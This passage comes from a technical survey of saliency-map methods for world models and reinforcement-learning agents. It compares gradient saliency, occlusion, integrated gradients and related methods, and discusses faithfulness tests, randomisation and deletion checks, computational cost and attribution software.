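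The movement does explain why SmoothGrad can blur a map. Suppose three noisy copies of an input put all the attribution at positions 10, 14 and 18 along a line. The ordinary average has three weak peaks. Essafouri and colleagues' alternative, WassersteinGrad, has one strong peak at 14. It converts each map into a distribution $\mu_i$ by taking absolute values and dividing by their sum. It then looks for the distribution that is cheapest to turn into all the others, where the cost of moving attribution grows with the square of the distance:

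$$\mu^* = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_{i=1}^{N} W_2^2(\mu, \mu_i)$$

WassersteinGrad's map has no signs, so it can't show whether more wind would raise or lower the rain. A second version restores the signs by multiplying the map by the gradient at the original input. With 20 noisy copies, WassersteinGrad took 14.6 seconds per map, compared with 7.4 for SmoothGrad and 0.4 for a single gradient.

To test faithfulness, they hid up to 15% of the points, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and filled the gaps from the surrounding values with a little noise. They also measured how much each map's pattern changed when they disturbed the input:

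| Method | Faithfulness, 1 hour | Faithfulness, 5 hours | Instability, 1 hour | Instability, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.810 | 0.739 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.809 | 0.757 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The two methods were equally faithful at one hour, and at five hours they differed by about one standard error. Both became less faithful at the longer horizon, and that drop was larger than the difference between them. They differed most clearly in stability, which deteriorated much more for integrated gradients.

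WassersteinGrad had the highest faithfulness at both horizons, but at five hours it led SmoothGrad by only 0.762 to 0.757, well within the error. Its maps were far more stable; at one hour, their instability was about a twentieth of SmoothGrad's. They were also the most spread out, and a broad, smooth map changes less under noise whether or not it is accurate.

These results all come from one network, one region, 100 events and one pairing of wind with rain. The network takes no actions and makes no random draws. An analyst who compares a world model's saliency maps for several noisy copies of a frame can also measure how far apart the maps' peaks are.

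### What carries an early frame's influence

An early frame can influence a late prediction through several routes, which differ between models. Yao and colleagues traced these routes by editing a model's internal activations once and letting it continue on its own. One step after the edit, they reset one part of the model's state to its value in an unedited run. They then averaged the edit's benefit over steps 9 to 24. If the benefit disappeared, the part they had reset was what carried it.

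These are the results on Cartpole, in percentage points, for the edit that inserts activations computed from the real frame:

| Model | Nothing reset | Newest code or frame reset | Older memory reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 12.9 | −1.2 | 12.0 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| STORM | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

In DIAMOND, almost all of the effect came from the newest generated frame, and little came from the three frames before it. In DreamerV3, the effect came from the recurrent state, and resetting the sampled code made almost no difference. In STORM, both the newest code and the transformer's stored history mattered.

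Resetting one part puts the model in a mixed state it would not normally reach, and that alone could disturb its predictions. To check this, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with random edits of the same size. In five of twelve comparisons, the reset removed clearly more benefit from the real edit than from the random one. On Cartpole, these included DreamerV3's recurrent state for both edits tested, and both parts of STORM for the edit in the table. They ran no such control for DIAMOND. The edits changed internal activations rather than frames, so the effect of hiding an image patch could take different routes through the model.

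How an analyst should attribute a late prediction depends on how information from real frames reaches it. DIAMOND conditions on only the last four frames, so once it has generated four of its own, a real frame can influence later predictions only through generated frames. The gradient for a real frame then runs through three denoising passes per generated frame, or 36 passes for a horizon of 12. Occlusion avoids that calculation, but it can detect the hidden object's influence only if the generated frames still reflect that object.

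In DreamerV3, the gradient may be less distorted over a long rollout than the number of sampled codes suggests, though it can still vanish. A frame enters the latent state through a sampled code, where the gradient is only a substitute. If the recurrent state then carries most of the frame's influence, the main route has one substitute derivative at the start and true derivatives afterwards, instead of a new substitute at each step.

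An analyst can also combine the reset with occlusion. For example, they could hide the ball in frame 10, restore the recurrent state at step 11 to its value in the untouched run, and compare the rewards predicted at step 14. If the effect of hiding the ball disappears, the recurrent state carried the ball's influence.

### When the rollout leaves the game

A late prediction may also describe something that would never happen in the environment. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* compared the latent states that models predicted with those they inferred from real observations. DreamerV3 and another agent, TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards on simple control tasks even when their predicted states were inaccurate after only a few steps. When the researchers removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its predicted states alone, performance fell sharply on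 two of three image-based tasks. Across 30 tasks learned from direct measurements instead of images, reward was uncorrelated with prediction accuracy 30 steps ahead.

Yao and colleagues originally planned to include Breakout and use the ball's position to judge the predictions. They replaced it with CoinRun because their detector found the ball in 86.4% of DIAMOND's predicted frames and 5.1% of STORM's, but in none of DreamerV3's 1,992 frames. They attribute the exclusion to these particular trained models and the measurement, not to a general weakness of the designs. The STORM model came from an interrupted training run.

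The latent state may still contain a ball that is missing from the predicted frame, because the image head can fail to draw something that the reward head still uses. But if the state has lost the ball, a saliency map of the reward predicted eight steps ahead can't show how the ball leads to a broken brick, even if the map describes the model accurately. Many such cases would be revealed by viewing the predicted frames and comparing the predicted rewards with the real ones before making the map.

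## Testing whether a saliency map is faithful

Even when the predicted rewards are accurate, a saliency map may not reflect what the model uses, and the model may not use what matters in the environment. These two problems are easy to confuse, as a weather example shows. Lucatelli and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network's forecast for a point inland, six hours after Hurricane Laura reached the coast in August 2020. The network predicted temperature well, and the map for temperature concentrated on recent temperatures nearby. It predicted rain badly, and the map for rain spread credit over many inputs, with the most going to conditions at high altitude. Moisture and wind, which drive rain, got little or no credit.

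Lucatelli and colleagues suggest that the network relied on large-scale weather patterns that merely correlate with rain. If so, the map is faithful and the problem is in the model. But the map could look the same if the network did use moisture and integrated gradients attributed its prediction to the wrong inputs, and only an experiment can distinguish these two cases.

Looking closely at a saliency map doesn't show whether it is faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the maps. In Breakout, the filter would outline the ball, paddle, bricks and digits, and many people would accept that as an explanation of a predicted reward.

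### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of whether a map depends on what the model has learned:

1. Make a map with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random values and make the map again.
3. Continue backwards, layer by layer, until every weight is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

If replacing the model's trained weights with random ones hardly changes the saliency map, the map can't explain what the model learned. A second test trains another network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and checks that its maps differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

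The gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed the first because its maps barely changed however many layers were randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the scores kept their signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

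Adebayo and colleagues attribute the surviving outline to multiplying by the input, which matters most when much of the image is zero. Breakout is an extreme case because most of its frame is black. With a black baseline, those pixels score zero for any model, trained or random, so the map will show the objects on the screen whatever the model does. A fairer comparison keeps the signs of the scores and leaves out pixels that equal the baseline.

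*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the test and also found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients dropped close to zero once the last layer was randomized.

There are serious objections to using the test to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that noise passes it easily. They studied structural similarity, a common measure that compares two maps patch by patch. They proved that uncorrelated noise minimises its expected value, provided the maps aren't negatively correlated. A method that returned new random noise each time would therefore score very well, and the gradient may score well partly because its maps are noisy.

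Binder and colleagues argue that randomising a network's top layers should change a faithful map only partly, because the lower layers stay intact and any input they ignore remains irrelevant. For example, if a world model's encoder discards the score digits, no reward head can depend on them, so their attribution should be zero both before and after the head's weights are randomised. Skip connections preserve even more of the network's original behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34 classifier, its class scores still correlated with the original ones.

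The result can also depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to it. They trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of the digit was missing, and guided backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. Rosynski and colleagues also reject the comparison with an edge detector, at least for game-playing agents, but they judged their maps by eye.

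Researchers still use the weight-randomisation test, but claim less for it. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied it to Aurora, a large weather model, in three cases with five random seeds each. When all the weights were random, the integrated-gradients maps became almost constant and the gradient maps kept very little spatial structure. The paper treats passing the test as necessary for trusting a map, but not as proof of scientific validity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise warns that a method can pass both randomisation tests and still be uninformative.

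### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, proposed a test that adds a constant to every input and adjusts the biases in the network's first layer to cancel it. They argue that the saliency maps should stay the same because the predictions do.

Suppose a model predicts $r = x$ from a pixel that runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Subtracting 0.5 from the pixel and adding 0.5 inside the model gives the same predictions. For a white pixel, the scores are:

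| Method | Pixel range 0 to 1 | Pixel range −0.5 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline value 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion, fill value 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion, black fill | 1 | 1 |

In the shifted model, a value of 0 means mid-grey, so the scores of 0.5 measure the effect of a different baseline or fill colour and aren't really errors. The test can reveal that an analyst chose a baseline or fill value without checking what it looks like on screen. It can't show that a method is good, because the gradient always passes, even when saturation leaves its map blank.

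### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

If a map is faithful, deleting the inputs it ranks highest should change the prediction quickly. A common summary is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Challagundla and colleagues define it in their software for world models as

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}(m_0 - m_k)$$

where $m_0$ is the original prediction and $m_k$ is the prediction after deleting the $k$ highest-ranked inputs. A higher value means a faster fall. The insertion test runs the other way: it starts from a baseline such as a blurred image, adds inputs in order of rank and checks how quickly the prediction rises.

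In the two-frame example, with a fill value of 0, deleting frame 2 first gives predictions of 1, 0.5 and 0, so the AOPC is 0.5. Deleting frame 1 first gives 1, 1 and 0, for an AOPC of 0.33. Integrated gradients and occlusion both rank frame 2 first, which gives the higher AOPC, while the gradient is zero for both frames and so doesn't rank them. With a fill value of 0.5, either order gives 1, 1 and 0.75, so the test can't distinguish the two orders.

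The deletion test closely resembles occlusion, which can give occlusion an unfair advantage. If both use the same patches and fill value, the patch that occlusion ranks highest is by definition the one whose deletion lowers the prediction most, so no other method can do better on the first deletion. Occlusion can do worse than other methods on later deletions because it scores redundant patches too low.

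Deletion tests can also favour methods whose own baseline matches the fill, as the results for blurred and noise baselines suggested. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Deletion tests can also contradict randomisation tests. When Binder and colleagues replaced patches with blurred ones, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients, although both had done better than it in the randomisation test.

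Deletion also produces off-distribution inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a variant that tries to fix this, called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It deletes the top-ranked pixels from all the images, trains a new classifier on the result and measures its accuracy. By this standard, the gradient and integrated gradients were no better than a random ranking, though some methods that average over noisy copies of the image were better.

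ROAR's weakness is that it tests a retrained network instead of the original. If a world model predicts rewards from the digits and an analyst deletes them, the retrained model can learn to use the ball instead. Its accuracy would hardly fall, so a correct map of the original model would look wrong. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since comparing three methods at five levels of deletion would require training 15 new world models.

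Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with retraining. The shape of the deleted area can reveal the class, so the retrained network can learn to predict the class from that shape. Their alternative, ROAD, avoids retraining and fills each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the deletion hard to detect. Essafouri and colleagues used a fill of this kind for the weather forecasts. In Breakout it would work well for the ball, since the neighbouring pixels are black, but badly for pixels inside a brick, because the average would restore the brick's colour and make those pixels seem irrelevant.

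A world model predicts a reward near zero for most Breakout frames, so deletion can't lower the prediction much. For these frames, the test has to measure changes in either direction or use a target other than predicted reward.

### Changing the game itself

In a simulated environment, unlike with photographs, an analyst can change the game's internal state, for example by moving the ball, and render the frames again instead of painting over pixels. The model then receives images that the game could have produced. The simulator also returns the true reward for the changed state, so one experiment can address both of the questions above.

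Suppose the ball is about to break a brick. The real reward is 1 and the model predicts 0.9. Three changes might give these results:

| Change in the simulator | Real reward | Predicted reward | Does the model use it? | Does it matter in the game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the ball elsewhere | 0 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Change the score digits | 1 | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Remove the brick | 0 | 0.9 | No | Yes |

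For this clip, a faithful map would highlight the ball and the digits but not the brick. To most people it would look wrong.

With a world model, a change to the scene must be consistent across all the real frames. If a ball were moved only in the last frame, it would seem to jump, and the model might react to the jump. The analyst should restart the simulator from an earlier state, render the whole clip, and use the same actions and random draws for the original and changed runs.

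In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen used such changes to check what researchers infer from saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps. Only three of those claims had further experimental evidence. They also trained agents on two Atari games and tested three claims of their own, using saliency maps based on gradients, blurring and masking whole objects. The agents were policies without memory, not world models.

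One claim was that a Breakout agent aims for the tunnel in the wall, based on the tunnel's high saliency. To test this, Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The pattern also didn't hold when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The saliency evidently depended on where the tunnel was.

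The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the score display was often as salient as the player's character. The researchers froze the display, made it count down, reset it occasionally or replaced it with random numbers. Agents did worse when the numbers were no longer in order, so they depended on the display, as the maps suggested. But the display's saliency changed in much the same way under all four interventions, and the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27. Enemies also seemed more salient near the player to people watching the maps, but measurements showed almost no relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer barely changed their saliency.

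Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their experiments support this, but they do not show that the maps were unfaithful. The tunnel test assumes that an agent that recognises tunnels will respond to them equally everywhere, but an agent trained on one fixed game may have learned about tunnels on one side only. In that case, a faithful map would change with the tunnel's position, and the mistake would be in the general claim about tunnels. A test of the map itself would compare it with changes in the network's output.

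More recent results are more favourable to saliency maps, at least when researchers combine the saliency over whole objects. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues trained Breakout agents with four learning algorithms and added up the saliency on each object. For two of the algorithms, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the other two. Recolouring the bricks made the first group of agents fail almost completely but left the second group's scores about the same. Changing the score display or the wall above it, which were not salient, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

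The researchers ran a similar test in a version of Pong with two balls, where agents could reach only one ball at a time. Over 100 trials per agent, the agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. The main findings also held when the researchers replaced their usual method with gradient, SmoothGrad or blurring maps. This is good evidence that saliency totalled over each object can identify a policy's strong dependencies. It provides little evidence about individual pixels, and the study did not test world models.

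### Planting a known cause

Another approach is to build a task in which the right map is known in advance. Yona and Greenfeld paired a photograph from a group that included espresso and bananas with one from a group that included baboons and payphones, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph for a trained network, but highlighted both photographs for an untrained one. The hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues added to Atari screens, described earlier, served the same purpose for occlusion.

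A saliency map for a world model could be tested on a version of Breakout in which a small light in the corner determines whether a broken brick earns a point. A faithful map of the predicted reward should include the light. The test works only if nothing else on the screen reveals the same information and the model predicts the reward accurately. Otherwise the model may not be using the light, and a map without it could be correct. A method that passes with one bright, isolated cue may still fail with a faint or redundant one.

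In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied why an agent that does well in a world model does worse in the real environment. They planted errors at known time steps. Their method attributes the drop in performance to time steps rather than pixels. It replays an episode with the world model's dynamics substituted at different sets of steps, then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the steps. To save computation, it starts with long blocks of steps, discards those that make no difference and splits the rest.

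In one experiment, an ordinary Pong simulator served as the world model, and a copy whose screen sometimes went black served as the real environment. The agent's score fell from 21 to 15. The screen went black 15 times in about 1,860 steps, but only the blackouts at steps 536 and 1,311 caused the loss, and the effect of the first of these two appeared 64 steps later. The method attributed the whole loss to these two steps. LIME and SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values, missed at least one of them.

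The researchers also applied the method to DIAMOND's predictions of Pong. These had no planted errors, so they replaced the model's predictions with real transitions, starting with the highest-ranked steps, until the predicted outcome was right. In 14 episodes this took an average of 2.7 replacements, against 6.0 when they ranked the steps by the error in the predicted frame, so the most visible errors were often not the ones that made the predicted outcome wrong.

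The method's guarantees assume that only a few steps matter and that their effects don't cancel out. The planted errors fit these assumptions well, but in a robot task with a different learned model, Li and colleagues could repair only 18 of 45 failed episodes by replacing fewer than half of the ten blocks of steps. An analyst could use the blackout experiment to test whether a saliency map identifies the right frames, by adding up the attributions in each frame and checking whether the frames that caused the loss rank above the 13 harmless blackouts. This can't test whether the map highlights the right part of a frame.

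### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at showing how a model responds to changes near the input. The result applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, where linearity means that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

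A model with one pixel shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the real value 1, and consider three models:

- $r = x$
- $r = \min(1, 2x)$
- $r = 3x$ up to $x = 0.5$, then $r = 2 - x$

All three models predict 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input, so by completeness the attribution is 1 for each. But if the pixel gets slightly darker, the prediction falls in the first model, stays the same in the second and rises in the third. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which will happen.

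Of the three methods compared here, the theorems cover only integrated gradients. Gradient saliency isn't complete, and its signed version directly shows whether a small increase in an input raises or lowers the prediction. Occlusion isn't complete either, since its scores need not add up, as the two-frame example showed. Both methods can still be unreliable for other reasons. The theorems describe what can happen across a class of models, so integrated gradients may still be informative about a particular one. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, as the simulator test does.

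### Whether maps help people

A faithful map may still be of little use to its reader. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online to test whether maps help people predict what an image classifier will do. Participants studied images together with the classifier's answers. Some also saw saliency maps, and a control group saw maps unrelated to the classifier. After every five images, participants predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without any maps.

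The scores below divide each group's accuracy by that of people who saw no maps. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement:

| Task | Gradient saliency | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on the background | 1.06 | 1.22* | 1.15 | 1.20* |
| Leaves from two plant families | 1.13* | 1.10 | 1.11* | 1.13* |
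| Two species of fox, which the classifier often confused | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Saliency maps helped people discover that the classifier relied on the background and see what distinguished the leaves, but none of the methods helped with the foxes. No single method was best on every task. Plain gradient saliency was among the weakest in the first task and the strongest in the second.

Colin and colleagues found a weak and possibly negative relationship between a method's deletion score and how much it helped participants. That doesn't invalidate deletion as a test of faithfulness, since a map can be accurate but hard to read. The participants were also not experts, and they worked with still images and two possible answers, a much simpler problem than a sequence of predicted rewards.

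Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed on the fox images because they show which regions the classifier uses but not what it detects there. Both species have ears and a snout in the same places, so highlighting them doesn't reveal which details matter. The same difficulty would arise in Breakout. If the ball is highlighted in every frame, the predicted reward could depend on the ball's position, speed or presence. A person would need to know which of these matters in order to predict what the model will do next.

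## The three methods side by side

In the two-frame example, both frames have a brightness of 1 and the predicted reward is at its ceiling of 1. Gradient saliency, occlusion and integrated gradients explain this prediction in three different ways. The table uses black, with a value of 0, as both the fill value and the baseline:

| Method | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
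| Occlusion | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The Shapley values average each frame's effect on the prediction over every order of revealing the frames. If both frames start black, revealing frame 1 raises the prediction from 0 to 0.5, and then revealing frame 2 adds another 0.5. In the opposite order, frame 2 adds 1 and frame 1 adds nothing. The averages are 0.25 for frame 1 and 0.75 for frame 2.

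The occlusion scores appear in the same calculation. Hiding one frame while the other stays visible removes the amount that frame adds when it is revealed last, which is 0 for frame 1 and 0.5 for frame 2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore describes occlusion as a Shapley estimate based on a single combination of inputs. Shapley values also include the order in which the older frame comes first, so they give it some credit.

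### When the methods must agree

Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion of a single pixel is also a gradient method in disguise. With a fill value and baseline of 0, three of the methods multiply the pixel's value by a gradient. They differ only in where they measure that gradient:

| Method | Gradient that multiplies the pixel's value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | The gradient at the real input | What would removing this pixel do if the model kept responding as it does now? |
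| Occlusion of one pixel | The average as this pixel alone fades in from 0 | What would removing this pixel do if everything else stayed? |
| Integrated gradients | The average as all pixels fade in from 0 together | How much of the difference from the baseline came from this pixel? |

If the gradient is constant over the range tested, the model is linear there, with $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, and all three methods give pixel $i$ the same score, $w_i x_i$.

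The model can behave differently outside that range. If both frames in the example had a brightness of 0.6, the memory $m$ would never rise above 0.9, so the ceiling would have no effect. All three methods and Shapley values would give 0.3 and 0.6. Plain gradient saliency would give 0.5 and 1, because it measures sensitivity.

Ancona and colleagues found one network that came close to this condition, a shallow one that classified film reviews as positive or negative. All the methods they tested gave equivalent scores for it. A world model with a deep encoder and a recurrent state is much less likely to behave this way.

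Occlusion and integrated gradients also agree under the weaker condition that each pixel's effect doesn't depend on the others. For example, if $r = x_1^2 + x_2$ and both inputs are 1, occlusion and integrated gradients both give 1 for each input, while gradient times input gives 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. If occlusion and integrated gradients disagree, some inputs must interact.

The totals can suggest what kind of interaction is present. In the two-frame example, the occlusion scores add up to 0.5 and the integrated gradients to 1, because the frames are partly redundant. In the earlier example of a ball and a brick, where the model predicts a reward only when both are present, the occlusion scores add up to 2 and the integrated gradients to 1. A large model may contain both kinds of interaction, and their effects can cancel in the totals.

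*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that they share a baseline, a path and a way of removing inputs. This is a good reason not to compare a map that uses a black baseline with one that uses a blurred fill. But the principle goes too far if applied strictly, because the gap between the totals from occlusion and integrated gradients correctly shows that the two frames are redundant, even though these methods always follow different paths.

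Ancona and colleagues saw a similar difference in a network that recognises handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, but occlusion did not. The researchers then removed pixels in the order each method scored them. Occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients order had the larger effect. They conclude that occlusion better describes the effect of each pixel alone, while integrated gradients better captures pixels that matter together. This was one image, but in their wider tests occlusion scores became steadily worse at predicting the effect of removing larger groups of inputs, which fits the explanation.

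### Cost

Suppose a model receives 16 frames of 64 × 64 pixels. Patches of 8 × 8 pixels divide each frame into 64 parts, so occlusion takes 1,024 runs, plus one on the untouched frames. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, which allows a rough comparison in forward passes:

| Method | Passes for one target | Cost for one target | Cost for 45 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
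| Gradient saliency | 1 forward, 1 backward | 3 | 91 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 150 | 4,550 |
| Occlusion | 1,025 forward | 1,025 | 1,025 |

Occlusion takes the most compute for a single target, but every run produces the predicted rewards for all 45 steps, so the same runs can be used to explain all 45 rewards. Gradient methods need a new backward pass for each target. By this estimate, occlusion takes less compute than integrated gradients when there are ten or more targets.

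The choice of method also depends on how much detail the analyst needs. Gradient methods score all 65,536 pixel positions, whereas occlusion here scores only 1,024 patches. Hiding one pixel at a time would take 65,536 runs. But if the question is about objects, occlusion needs only four runs, one each to hide the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score in all 16 frames.

In a recurrent model, hiding a patch in frame 12 leaves the states for frames 1 to 11 unchanged, so the analyst can store those states and start from frame 12. For a reward predicted at the last frame, this further reduces the number of model steps, from 16,384 to 8,704.

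If the model samples its latent codes, averaging over 20 shared noise sequences multiplies every figure in the table by 20.

Computing exact Shapley values for 1,024 patches is infeasible because it takes $2^{1024}$ runs, one for each combination of patches. Treating each whole frame as one input reduces this to 65,536 runs. Sampling 100 random orders of the patches takes about 102,000 runs and gives only an estimate.

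### Comparisons on one model

No published study appears to have run gradient saliency, occlusion and integrated gradients on the same latent dynamics model. Researchers have applied gradients to DreamerV3, token replacement to IRIS and integrated gradients to I-JEPA, each with a different target, so differences between the results could come from the method, the model or the target.

Other maps of Dreamer-type agents, such as those in *R2-Dreamer* and *ARB4WM* (2026), explain the policy and use occlusion alone. *ARB4WM* mapped four agents on a simulated arm-reaching task, before and after small changes to the image designed to mislead them. For two agents, the maps were comparatively diffuse under several kinds of attack. *ARB4WM* interprets this as a sign that the policy may have come to depend on a broader area. With occlusion alone, it is hard to rule out that the attacks only changed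 how the policy reacted to the covered patches.

This focus on policies is typical of the field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes integrated gradients, maps of whole objects and several other saliency methods as ways to explain an agent's decisions.

The closest comparison of methods comes from robot control, where Dai and colleagues trained policies for two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, to reach a red ball. The policies received 64 × 64 camera images and had recurrent memory. Some also received joint positions and speeds, and some trained in scenes whose colours and textures changed at random.

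The researchers compared occlusion, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which combines a convolutional layer's feature maps using weights derived from their gradients. They found occlusion the easiest to interpret across all the agents and used only that method for the rest of the paper. They chose it by eye, which shows that the occlusion maps were readable but not that they were more faithful.

Occlusion also needed a correction first. When Dai and colleagues blurred part of the image, some agents mistook the blurred spot for the target. Replacing the blur with the matching part of an average frame reduced these artifacts.

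Even the corrected maps sometimes conflicted with the agents' performance. In one test, the researchers added a red cube to the scene as a distraction:

| Agent | Does the map highlight the cube? | Success without the cube | Success with the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, random scenes, camera only | No | 98.3% | 91.3% |
| Fetch, random scenes, camera and joints | Yes | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Jaco, fixed scenes, camera only | Strongly | 99.5% | 27.4% |
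| Jaco, fixed scenes, camera and joints | Barely | 99.5% | 25.8% |

The cube misled both Jaco agents almost equally, but only one agent's saliency map clearly highlighted it. For Fetch, the agent whose map did not highlight the cube lost more performance than the agent whose map did. Dai and colleagues conclude that saliency maps should not be the only tool for analysing an agent.

These conflicts don't prove that the maps were wrong. The success rates average over several trained copies of each agent, while the maps come from the best copy. A map of one frame can also miss an effect that reaches the policy through its memory.

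The choice of saliency method may matter less when scores are summed over whole objects. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* summed saliency this way and reached the same main findings with several methods. A similar comparison could be run on a world model by summing each method's scores over the ball, paddle, bricks and digits, and checking the totals by changing those objects in the simulator.

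### How often explanations disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how much explanations of the same prediction differ. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. The interviewees cared most about whether two methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign. Almost all thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable.

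The researchers compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They did not include occlusion, although LIME and KernelSHAP also hide parts of the input.

One network sorted criminal defendants into high and low risk using seven features. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Each method in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other.

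The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably due to the methods measuring different things, and doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

The researchers also tested an LSTM that sorted news articles by topic. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. This measure can understate how much two methods agree. If one method put a new word first and moved the others down one place, the two lists would share 10 of their 11 words but have none in the same position. Plain gradients and gradient times input overlapped by 61% when position was ignored.

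For an image classifier, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when each pixel counted separately. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, had a correlation of 0.90. Scoring larger regions may well improve agreement, but these results alone can't show that because the methods also differ.

Krishna and colleagues also asked people who work with explanations how they resolve disagreements. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

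Later papers have tried to explain or reduce the disagreement. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses simulations to examine what the methods compute, and looks at how the choice of baseline and the way maps are displayed can lead to misinterpretation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead adds agreement between explanations to the model's training objective. Agreement produced this way doesn't show that the explanations are right, because training could achieve it by making the model more nearly linear.

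The three methods can also give the same unhelpful result. In the earlier model with a wall pixel that never changes in training, gradient saliency, occlusion with a black fill and integrated gradients from a black baseline all rank that pixel first.

### Software

Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, includes all three methods compared here. Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, counts more than 35 ready-made methods in the library. Captum works with any PyTorch model, but it isn't designed for the several inputs and outputs of a world model, so the analyst has to write a function that takes the frames, fixes the actions and random draws, runs the rollout and returns the target.

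Keeping the noise fixed takes particular care with integrated gradients, because software may process the 50 steps along the path as one batch, and the model may draw separate noise for each step.

Poupart built TDHook for models that have several inputs and outputs or consist of several networks, both of which are common in reinforcement learning. It offers more than 25 methods, including gradient saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The paper mentions occlusion only as possible future work. Integrated gradients is the only attribution method with a tutorial listed on TDHook's *Methods* page.

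In Poupart's benchmark, TDHook ran integrated gradients up to twice as fast as Captum when there were several targets. Captum used memory efficiently but was slower, which Poupart attributes to it computing gradients for one number at a time.

The paper demonstrates TDHook on a chess network with separate outputs for the next move and the chance of winning. In one position, Black could force checkmate in two moves. The gradient map for the best move gave positive scores to the rook and bishop that carry out the checkmate. The map for the chance of winning also gave a high score to White's queen, which Black's knight could capture. A world model's reward and value heads need the same separate analysis.

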